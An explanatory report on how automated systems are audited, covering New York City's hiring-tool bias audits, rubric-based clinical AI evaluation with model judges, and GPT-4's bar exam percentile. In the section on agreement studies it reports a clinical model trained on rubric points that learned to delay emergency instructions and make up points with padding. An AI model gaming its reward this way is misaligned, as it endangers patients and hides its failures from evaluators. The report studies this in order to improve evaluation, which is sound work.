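With 10,000 candidates from each group, the employer would advance about 4 from the narrow group and 766 from the wide one, a ratio of roughly 0.006. A lower cut-off of 42 would disadvantage the wide group instead. About 72% of the wide group would pass, compared with about 91% of the narrow group, a ratio of 0.79.

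Filippi and colleagues designed this example to make the median fail, so they also looked for the problem in real data. A recruitment company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100, and it used 50 as its cut-off. The data covered 77,460 candidates whose sex and ethnicity were known. For each model, they calculated the ratios by sex and by ethnicity, at both the median and the company's cut-off, then checked whether any group's two ratios fell on opposite sides of 0.8. This happened in four of the 20 comparisons, all by ethnicity.

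| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The disagreement over Model 1 is trivial, a shift of 0.014 that crosses the line. Using the median produced a false alarm for Model 2. Models 3 and 5 are real misses, with ratios about 0.10 lower at the company's cut-off than at the median. But the ratio for Black candidates under Model 3 was also 0.72 at the median, so anyone who read an audit of that model would already have had a reason to investigate.

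Agreement in 16 of 20 settings is only mildly reassuring, because the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where Filippi and colleagues had expected the two calculations to give similar results. An employer with hundreds of applicants for each job may advance only the top few per cent, and the constructed example suggests that the median is a much worse guide at such a high cut-off.

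Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other reports the share of possible cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. The average would have missed the same two disparities, at 0.83 and 0.84. The share would have caught them, at 0.65 and 0.66 against a suggested minimum of 0.8, but it also tends to flag more groups than the other measures do. They accept that using the actual cut-off is better when it is known. That seems the simplest repair, though it is harder when several employers share one audit, because each may set its own cut-off.

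### What employers published

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching. As far as they know, the city keeps no public collection of the reports, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each tool and type of job separately. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500.

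Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race and ethnicity or by race and sex combined. Gerchick and colleagues also counted each set of results separately, so that one tool's comparisons by sex and by race were two sets. Of these sets, 23% had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those low-ratio sets, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

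The 53% figure is easy to overinterpret, because a tool that treats everyone alike will sometimes produce a low ratio by chance when an audit makes many small comparisons. The city's sample report has 23 ratios, some for groups of a few dozen people or fewer.

The data behind the ratios are a bigger concern. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rule allows when there is too little historical data, and the researchers could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used. In one audit that used test data, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function in Python. Random scores produce ratios near 1 in any large sample, whatever the tool does. Another test data set gave every group the same selection rate.

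The rule also lets auditors pool historical data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or no data about its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the hiring-software company HireVue, and these reports seem to share some underlying results. An applicant who finds the report on JetBlue's website would reasonably assume that it describes JetBlue's hiring.

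Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Most of these came from DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining data sometimes meant that the comparison group was not the most selected one. Two tools from HackerRank posed a different problem. One was a plagiarism detector, so a high "selection" rate was a disadvantage. The audits left a lot out, and they also lacked the consistency that a fixed formula is supposed to provide.

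Many reports also lacked basic information. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date on which the employer first used the tool, which the law requires. In 62%, they could not identify the job, which employers do not have to state.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

The rule requires auditors to count applicants who do not disclose their race or sex, but to leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and that several left out far more people than they included.

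They then calculated how far the missing applicants could move each ratio. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and u applicants are of unknown group. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

s / (n + u) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + u) / (n + u)

Dividing each limit by the rate of the most selected group, which they hold fixed, gives a range for the impact ratio.

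The city's sample report shows how much people of unknown race or sex could change the ratio. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), a ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640, or 26.6%, and the ratio would be 0.51. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

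On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that such an extreme assumption is unlikely to hold. They also tried assuming that applicants with missing demographic data had the same demographic mix as the rest, which cut the figure to 28%. In the city's sample, about 38 of the 250 applicants with missing data would then be Black. If the tool had rejected all 38, the ratio would be 0.77.

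Both percentages give the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 in a worst case. They don't estimate how many tools have a disparity, and the share of ratios actually below 0.8 could be much lower. If the tools treated the missing applicants from each group as they treated the known ones, the ratios would not change. But the reports don't rule out the worse cases, and a ratio printed as 0.84 gives readers little sense of how wide the range of possible values is.

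The auditor could easily narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the auditor can usually find out. If the sample report had stated that 120 of the 250 advanced, at most 130 could have been rejected Black applicants, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.63. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the number selected, but Local Law 144 does not require it.

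### Missing reports

In an earlier study, *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each, in autumn 2023. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about retail or warehouse work.

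The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one of them needs an audit, and each employer judges for itself whether it is covered. A missing report could mean that the employer has no such tool, that its tool is outside the law, or that it is hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

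Some employers were probably hiding results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below four-fifths. One employer removed a report with low ratios before the students began their search, though Wright and colleagues do not know why. Employers had a financial incentive to withhold low ratios, because a year of daily violations would cost at most $1,500 × 365 = $547,500, while a published low ratio could help a plaintiff in a discrimination case that costs much more.

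The reports that employers did post looked good. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct reports, and only nine (about 2%) were below 0.8. Elsewhere the paper gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which does not match this count.

Wright and colleagues' 2% is the share of ratios that were low, whereas the 53% in the later study by Gerchick and colleagues is the share of audits with at least one low ratio. If an audit has 23 ratios, as in the city's sample, and each independently has a 9 in 386 chance of being low, the chance that at least one is low is 1 − (377/386)^23, or about 42%. Real ratios from one audit are not independent, and the two samples differ, so the calculation shows only that both findings could be right.

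Employers with worse results had more reason not to post them, so the published ratios taken together are an unreliable picture of hiring software in New York. Selective posting does not make any individual ratio less accurate.

### How companies and newspapers described the audits

The law required only a calculation and its publication, not proof that hiring software was unbiased. When enforcement began, however, NBC News said in a headline that companies would have to prove their AI hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", and Gizmodo reported that they would need to show it was free of racial and gender bias.

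Gerchick and colleagues cite the recruiting-software company Sense, which announced that it had passed its bias audit, although the law sets no passing standard. Sense added that the audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The researchers could not find the number of applicants in each group, or how many were missing from the calculations, in the public version of the audit. Even a complete audit with every ratio at 1 would show only that the tool selected groups of each sex and race at equal rates in one set of data. It would not cover age or disability, or test whether the scores predict anything about the job.

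Auditors sometimes encouraged these readings. BABL AI recorded tools as having "passed" various audit standards, including in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm failed a tool on any point. Another auditor's dashboard showed every result in green, meaning "clear", for an audit that used only test data.

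Other auditors named their reports more carefully. DCI put quotation marks around "Bias Audit" in the titles of its HireVue reports and accurately called its report for Wells Fargo an "Impact Ratio Analysis". Wright and colleagues also avoid the statutory name, because the audits measure one kind of bias for a narrow set of groups. They write "disparate impact audit" instead. That term is more precise, but the objection Watkins and colleagues made to the software toolkits also applies to it, because the calculation is not the legal test.

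These documents are good evidence that some vendors and auditors claimed more than their results supported. They are weaker evidence of how common this was, because Gerchick and colleagues noted striking examples as they read and did not count them. The documents don't show what readers believed, and neither study asked the people who buy and use the software. A human resources manager may have taken "passed" to mean that the tool was lawful, or may have dismissed it as marketing and asked for the tables.

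Job applicants may rarely have seen the reports. The students often failed to find them within half an hour, after clicking through 19 pages on average. When they thought they had found an audit report, they were right only 31% of the time. An applicant who never finds the ratios cannot be misled by them, but may still have seen the headlines. Even an applicant who found and understood a ratio would not know whether to prefer the tool to a human recruiter, because employers do not have to publish ratios for their recruiters.

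An official passing mark would be one way to stop vendors from inventing their own. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum ratio, though they admit it would be arbitrary and blunt. Gerchick and colleagues would instead have auditors reach an overall determination under published guidelines. A minimum would at least give "passed" a definite meaning, but it would also make low results more damaging to publish. If the median calculation stayed in place, a tool could also pass the audit and still fall below the minimum at the employer's own cut-off. Guidelines that also covered missing data and real cut-offs would take longer to write, but they look like the better option.

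The audits may still have done some good. Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is that it makes employers measure what their tools do and perhaps decide they don't need them. One employer told them it had complied by no longer using such tools for jobs in New York City. Dropping the tools could reduce algorithmic bias without reducing discrimination, depending on how the recruiters who replace the software behave.

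### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcement agency

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits.

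Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The violations are potential rather than proven, but a gap of 1 to 17 is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. DCWP did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, so its review was itself a partial implementation of the city's rule. Anyone who heard that the regulator had checked 32 companies and found one fault would have had good reason to trust the rest, but that trust would probably have been misplaced for several of them.

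The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so all of them had published something. The review did not cover employers with no report, where the more serious violations might be.

DCWP relies mainly on complaints to find violations. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general information line, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

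DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying on complaints. The point about resources is fair, but the one about evidence is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and seldom receives them would see little sign of non-compliance even if it were common. Timko and Schmidt count 13 recommendations, of which DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. It agreed to publish clearer instructions for complaints, track them properly, review bias audits more thoroughly with technical help, and monitor whether employers renew them each year. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it may look into some.

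Wright and colleagues read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it.

The audit industry has mostly responded by telling employers to prepare. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, accept the Comptroller's findings and expect more structured enforcement. DCI sells these audits and produced most of those with ratios above 1. DLA Piper, a law firm, advises employers not to assume that a vendor's audit complies with the law. Both firms stand to gain if employers take the law more seriously, but the advice is sound given what the Comptroller found.

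Better enforcement would not change the measurements. The median calculation, the pooled data and the exclusion of unknown applicants are all features of the rule, so a fully compliant report can have all three. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the year from July 2026, lists many planned rules but none on hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not amend Local Law 144.

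Federal action may change the audits. The city's rule contains its own definition of the impact ratio, so the ratio would remain if the EEOC withdrew the federal guidelines. But Local Law 144 takes its racial, ethnic and sex categories from the annual workforce report, which the EEOC plans to end. If the report ends, the city may have to write its own list of categories.

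## Clinical guidelines turned into scores, compared with clinicians' judgment

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that a doctor applies to one patient at a time. It has no formula like the one New York's auditors had, so turning it into a score means deciding what to keep. The resulting scores are easier to check than a hiring audit because clinicians can read the same answer or note that a program scored and judge it themselves.

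### From a recommendation to a score

Suppose a guideline panel recommends a drug as the first treatment for a form of arthritis. The panel rates the evidence as strong, makes an exception for pregnancy, tells doctors to consider the patient's preferences and asks for regular blood tests. A developer wants to score a chatbot on whether its advice follows the guideline.

Whoever turns a guideline into a score must choose which recommendations to test, and clear-cut ones are the easiest to score. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, warn that rubrics can narrow during construction toward what people can label reliably. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, scored treatment plans for 19 of 20 published rheumatology cases, excluding one of primary Sjögren syndrome, which has no single treatment algorithm. Tempest-Walters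 sensibly fixed the exclusion rule before scoring, but the rule removed a case in which the guideline leaves a lot to the doctor's judgment.

Clinicians then turn each recommendation into a rubric item that a marker can call met or not met, such as "recommends the drug". This can easily leave out the strength of the evidence, since a recommendation backed by large trials and one backed by expert opinion produce the same kind of item. The other parts of the recommendation are scored only if someone writes items for them. Without an item on blood tests, an answer that omits them loses no points, and an answer that respects the patient's wish for a different drug may lose points.

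Physicians who write a separate rubric for each case can account for details such as whether the patient is pregnant. This is expensive, so developers look for cheaper methods. *Health-SCORE* (2026), a method for training health models, groups similar case-specific items and reduces them to 29 general criteria. For example, several items about particular invented claims can become one rule against unsupported claims. The general rule can be reused across cases, but graders can no longer tell from it which claim would be dangerous for a particular patient.

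The items also need weights. In a common scheme, each item carries points, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum. A rubric for a conversation about chest pain might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 each for explaining possible causes, asking about other symptoms, using plain language and advising on follow-up. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance earns 20/30, or 67%. An answer that only says, in plain language, to call an ambulance earns 15/30, or 50%, though most doctors would presumably prefer it.

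Finally, a model judge reads the answer and marks each item. It can misread the answer, and even a perfect judge cannot restore anything lost in earlier steps.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench is a large example, although its criteria come from individual physicians rather than a guideline panel. The 2025 version has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. In a conversation about insulin, for example, an answer earns 5 points if it "Explains indication for insulin therapy", according to UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model marks answers against the criteria, and the total is divided by the maximum possible score, according to HTN's *openai introduces healthbench benchmark for evaluating capabilities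 of health ai systems* (2025).

The physicians' work seems to be worth the expense. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a review of rubric-based testing, cites a study in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. HealthBench's themes also go beyond factual recall to include emergency referrals, asking for missing context and responding under uncertainty.

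Two of HealthBench's design choices limit what a score means. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark, classes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory, meaning that points on one item can make up for a failure on another, as in the chest pain example. ClinConsensus instead requires an answer to reach a threshold of coverage. The paper also notes that HealthBench does not specifically cover Chinese guidelines. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model would follow the guidelines that apply to a doctor in Shanghai.

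A newer version, HealthBench Professional, tests questions that clinicians ask. Its 525 cases cover consultations about care, writing and documentation, and medical research. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the benchmark's score, from 0 to 100, is adjusted for length because longer responses can influence automated marking. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric in three phases, according to the abstract in Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*.

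As of July 2026, LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, a third-party tracker, listed three scores, the highest of which was 60.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October, still lists a HealthBench section in its contents. OpenAI chose the cases partly because they were difficult for its own leading models, and a model can earn 60 points by doing most things right in every case or everything right in some of them. A score of 60.5 therefore does not mean that the model handles about 60% of clinicians' questions correctly.

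OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's marking on the original benchmark with physicians' marking and found that the model agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another (The Decoder, *openai says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*). *RubriX* (2026) lists 29,511 met-or-not-met judgments in the physician-labelled data, each based on labels from two to five physicians. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can apply criteria of the kind tested, but it doesn't show that the criteria contain everything a good answer needs. The Decoder's headline claim that OpenAI's models "outperform doctors" depends on the criteria as well as the marking, and the article qualifies it with "at least on this test".

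### A consistent judge in rheumatology

The 19 rheumatology cases show the difference between a judge's consistency and its correctness. For each fictional patient, an earlier study had published treatment plans from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of rheumatology specialists. Tempest-Walters gave all 57 plans to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with the relevant guideline from EULAR, the European rheumatology association. The judge rated each plan low, medium or high (1 to 3) on whether the recommended treatment followed the guideline and on whether the evidence in the guideline document supported the reasons given.

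The judge scored every plan twice. Tempest-Walters measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between plans. An ICC of 1 means that the two runs matched perfectly. The ICC was 0.83 for following the guideline and 0.77 for evidence, which is good by common conventions. Both figures compare the judge only with itself, since no rheumatologist marked the plans for comparison.

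| Judge's marks for 19 plans from each source | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Specialist board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows guideline: average mark | 2.00 | 2.16 | 2.53 |
| Follows guideline: plans marked high | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| Supported by evidence: average mark | 1.95 | 2.11 | 1.95 |
| Supported by evidence: plans marked high | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The board's plans ranked first for following the guideline. Their average score for evidence tied with GPT-3.5's and was lower than GPT-4's. The averages and counts imply that the judge gave the lowest mark for evidence to nine of the board's 19 plans and five of GPT-4's.

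Tempest-Walters offers a convincing explanation. The specialists wrote brief justifications and used some treatments whose supporting evidence was outside the guideline document. The models more often gave reasons that the judge could find in that document. The judge was therefore measuring how well the stated reasons matched one document, but a reader who saw only the label "evidential alignment" might conclude that specialists reason less soundly than GPT-4. The sample is also too small to rank anyone, since GPT-4's lead over the board is three one-step differences across 19 plans.

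### Changing the judge's instruction

A judge's results also depend on how strict it is instructed to be. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*One note in three*, 2026) measured this with AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a consultation. They put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products and had AI models search the 565 resulting notes for errors. The models found 5,898 candidate errors that seemed important enough to review. Two models then tried to refute each one, with a third breaking ties, and 618 remained. By that count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error.

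Fox and colleagues then took 1,295 of the candidate errors and changed the instruction for one of the two reviewing models. The original instruction was to reject a candidate if rejecting it was at all defensible. The new one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable. The model, notes and settings stayed the same. The model confirmed 121 candidates (9.3%) under the strict instruction and 1,023 (79.0%) under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

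All the changes went in the same direction, and the lenient review kept every error that the full panel had confirmed, so the changes don't show that the judge was erratic. The two instructions define "error" differently, and both definitions are reasonable for some purpose. A hospital looking for dangerous mistakes might prefer the strict one, while a doctor about to sign a note might want the lenient one. Whoever writes the instruction in effect sets the standard, so an error rate published without the instruction is close to meaningless.

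Two clinicians reviewed samples without knowing the panel's decisions. They upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw and judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors. This suggests that the strict panel left out many real problems, but 13 is a small number, and Fox and colleagues drew them from candidates that the panel had rejected despite rating them important.

### Missing facts

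An omission is harder to detect than a false statement because it leaves no text for the judge to check. In a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of notes they had checked and completed. Some copies lacked one fact, while others had a fact added or altered. The researchers then measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the original, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 0.5.

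Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but the four designs told to check completeness scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on missing facts. In practice, a judge sees a single note without the original for comparison. Two of the four designs gave yes-or-no verdicts and flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones.

Detection improved when the judge listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Two methods did this, and the more sensitive one still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. It also flagged 6.2% of the complete notes.

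These results may understate what newer judges can do. Fox and colleagues ran the eight designs without a reasoning step, to match the low cost of everyday evaluation. When they tried one of the completeness designs on a second family of models, whose reasoning they could not switch off, it caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. Physicians also missed most omissions in a study of AI-drafted patient messages that Fox and colleagues cite, catching only about a quarter to a third. But the physicians caught other errors at roughly the same rate, whereas the judges' weakness was specific to omissions.

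That weakness matters for rubrics that lack an item on follow-up. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine a note that omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A team could add the missing criterion so that the rubric's text matches the clinical standard, but the judge might still not notice the omission.

### Suicide risk

Clinicians often assess suicide risk with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions about the wish to be dead, suicidal thoughts, methods, intent, plans and past suicidal behaviour. The answers help them decide how urgently someone needs care. Tests of chatbots can be much narrower. In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a summary on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) reports that a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts.

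Showing a banner is only weak evidence that a chatbot responded well, although not showing one is a serious failure. The count leaves out whether the chatbot asked about a plan or an earlier attempt, could tell a passing thought from an intention to act, or followed up. A chatbot that showed the banner to everyone who mentioned sadness would get a perfect score. Moen also reports that none of 29 mental-health chatbots met a more demanding, full crisis-response standard, though the total does not show which parts they failed.

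Some newer evaluations cover a wider range of conversations. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 14 behaviours across 77 model variants, using over 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as role-play about suicide. A test made up only of explicit statements would have missed this. In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), OpenAI criticises most earlier evaluations for focusing on emergencies and using broad, predefined criteria. It developed its own benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to cover everyday conversations as well. Simulated conversations still can't show what happens to a person afterwards.

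### When the clinicians disagree

These comparisons use clinicians as the reference, but clinicians often disagree. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged which warnings from an AI auditor were meaningful. The urologists had the same transcripts and guidelines, but their agreement was only slight to fair, so the auditor's accuracy depended on which urologist served as the reference. Fox and colleagues cite an older study in which pairs of ratings of 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07.

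The written record can be unreliable too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the collection where they broke discrepancies down by type, missing facts were the most common. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because a concise note can reasonably leave things out.

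A defender of automated scoring can argue from this that doctors applying the full standard don't reach a single verdict that a score could fail to capture. If two doctors' ratings of the same note are almost unrelated, a judge that applies written criteria the same way every time might be an improvement. Anyone can also read and challenge those criteria, which is harder to do with a doctor's impression.

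This argument is partly right. Vague questions cause some of the disagreement, and a rubric can reduce it. When two clinicians graded the severity of 32 scribe errors against a written rubric, 25 of their grades matched the ones AI models had assigned, and none differed by more than one level. A panel's majority vote is also not necessarily correct just because its members are doctors.

But disagreement among experts doesn't make the judge right. If the experts' errors are partly independent, adding experts helps. Suppose that each physician recognises an unsafe answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of three recognises it is

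0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

and with five physicians it rises to about 0.84. Real physicians share training and habits, so the gain would be smaller. A judge's systematic errors do not average out in this way. In an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, judges given a pass-or-fail prompt passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Running such a judge again would mostly repeat the mistake. Combining several models did not help much either: the panels agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge, and the models agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

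How to handle disagreement among clinicians depends on the item being marked. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish questions with a definite answer, such as whether a note kept the emergency instruction, from questions of judgment, such as whether the note is complete enough. If clinicians disagree about the emergency instruction, somebody has made a mistake, and the panel should resolve the disagreement before anyone scores the judge. Several answers about completeness may be defensible, so a fair report would show where the judge falls within the clinicians' range. Averaging results across both kinds of question hides the errors as well as the legitimate differences.

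### Guideline, panel or patient outcomes

Each possible reference has a weakness. A guideline is public and has a date, so others can repeat the comparison. But it can be incomplete or out of date, and the rheumatology specialists lost marks for relying on evidence outside the guideline. A panel can take account of the individual patient, but it is expensive and may be inconsistent.

For some tools, patient outcomes offer a way to avoid both problems. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an American surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1,414,006 patients. The records showed who had died or had complications, so researchers could check the predictions against what happened. There is no similar record for a paragraph of medical advice. The patient may ignore it, see a doctor anyway or recover without help.

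Recorded outcomes also reflect what clinicians did. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that treatment changes the outcome a model is meant to predict, and that clinicians' decisions affect which events enter the records and when. If a model correctly flags a deteriorating patient and staff prevent the predicted outcome, the alert can look like a false alarm.

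Clinicians' actions can also make a model look better than it is. Researchers tested an early version of a widely known sepsis model from Epic, an electronic health records company, by measuring how often it ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 when the researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. Much of the model's apparent accuracy may have come from the staff's own suspicions, although the two scores cover different sets of predictions and patients. An updated version's scores fell only slightly in a similar check, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so the effect has to be measured for each model.

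The reference should therefore match the claim. A guideline is the right reference for checking whether a chatbot follows that guideline, and a blinded panel is the best available reference for judging whether an answer is safe and complete. A company that says its product improves patients' health needs a study comparing outcomes in patients treated with and without it. A HealthBench score can't support that claim, however closely its judge's grades match physicians' grades.

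### What agreement shows

An agreement study shows how closely a model judge matches clinicians on cases like those tested, under the rubric they were given. Such studies are useful, but many developers skip them. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used model judges. Thirteen of those studies had no human expert validation, and the rest used a median of three experts.

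The headline percentage can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that their judge matched the majority of experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases, with a kappa of 0.667. These two numbers imply that chance would have produced about 50% agreement, so the judge achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance.

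Even a high percentage of agreement can hide the errors that matter most. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which a judge and clinicians disagree about 10 of 100 notes. The judge misses five unsafe notes and wrongly flags five safe ones, so agreement is 90% whether 50 of the notes are unsafe or only five. If 50 are unsafe, the judge catches 45 of them and kappa is 0.8. If five are unsafe, it catches none and kappa is slightly below zero. GPT-4.1 could similarly agree with physicians overall on HealthBench but mark a rare, dangerous item poorly. For this reason, Abou Mrad and colleagues ask for results on each criterion, including the number of failures missed.

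An agreement figure also becomes less informative once developers use the judge to improve the system. They then choose prompts or train models to score well with the judge, which can reward answers whose mistakes it misses. In one study of clinical consultations that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a model was trained with the sum of its rubric points as the reward. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the lost points with additional advice. On physician-written criteria kept out of training, its answers became less appropriate than before. Developers would have learned little about such answers from an agreement study done before training, because the model was not yet writing them.

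## Professional exams, legal rubrics and benchmarks compared with expert work

Instead of writing a rubric, developers can use the exam a profession already gives its candidates. The best-known example is the American bar exam, which OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 2023. GPT-4 is now out of date, but the case is still useful because OpenAI's claim was precise enough to check.

### GPT-4's percentile

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI said that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored around the bottom 10%, according to insideHPC's *OpenAI Annouces GPT-4, Scores in Top 10% on Bar Exam* (2023). The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half and 140 out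 of 200 on the written half, for a total of 298 out of 400.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of GPT-4's reported percentile. OpenAI had cited none, and the exam's administrators do not publish percentiles. The researchers who ran the simulation had mentioned "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration" in a footnote to an early draft. The best-known charts online came from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

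February is an unusual month to choose because many people who fail the exam in July retake it then, and they tend to score lower than first-time candidates. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time candidates, assuming that their scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 287.6. About 62% of them would score below GPT-4. About 31% would score below 270, the most common passing mark, so GPT-4's percentile among those who passed was

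(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 31/69 ≈ 45%

The paper's abstract gives this figure as 48, but its main text and the arithmetic both support 45.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

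VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the simulation rejected Martínez's conclusion. Martínez, quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, considers the fairest comparison to be with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. That seems right. Although a percentile among February candidates can be accurate, few readers of "the top 10% of test takers" would have pictured a group in which most people had already failed once.

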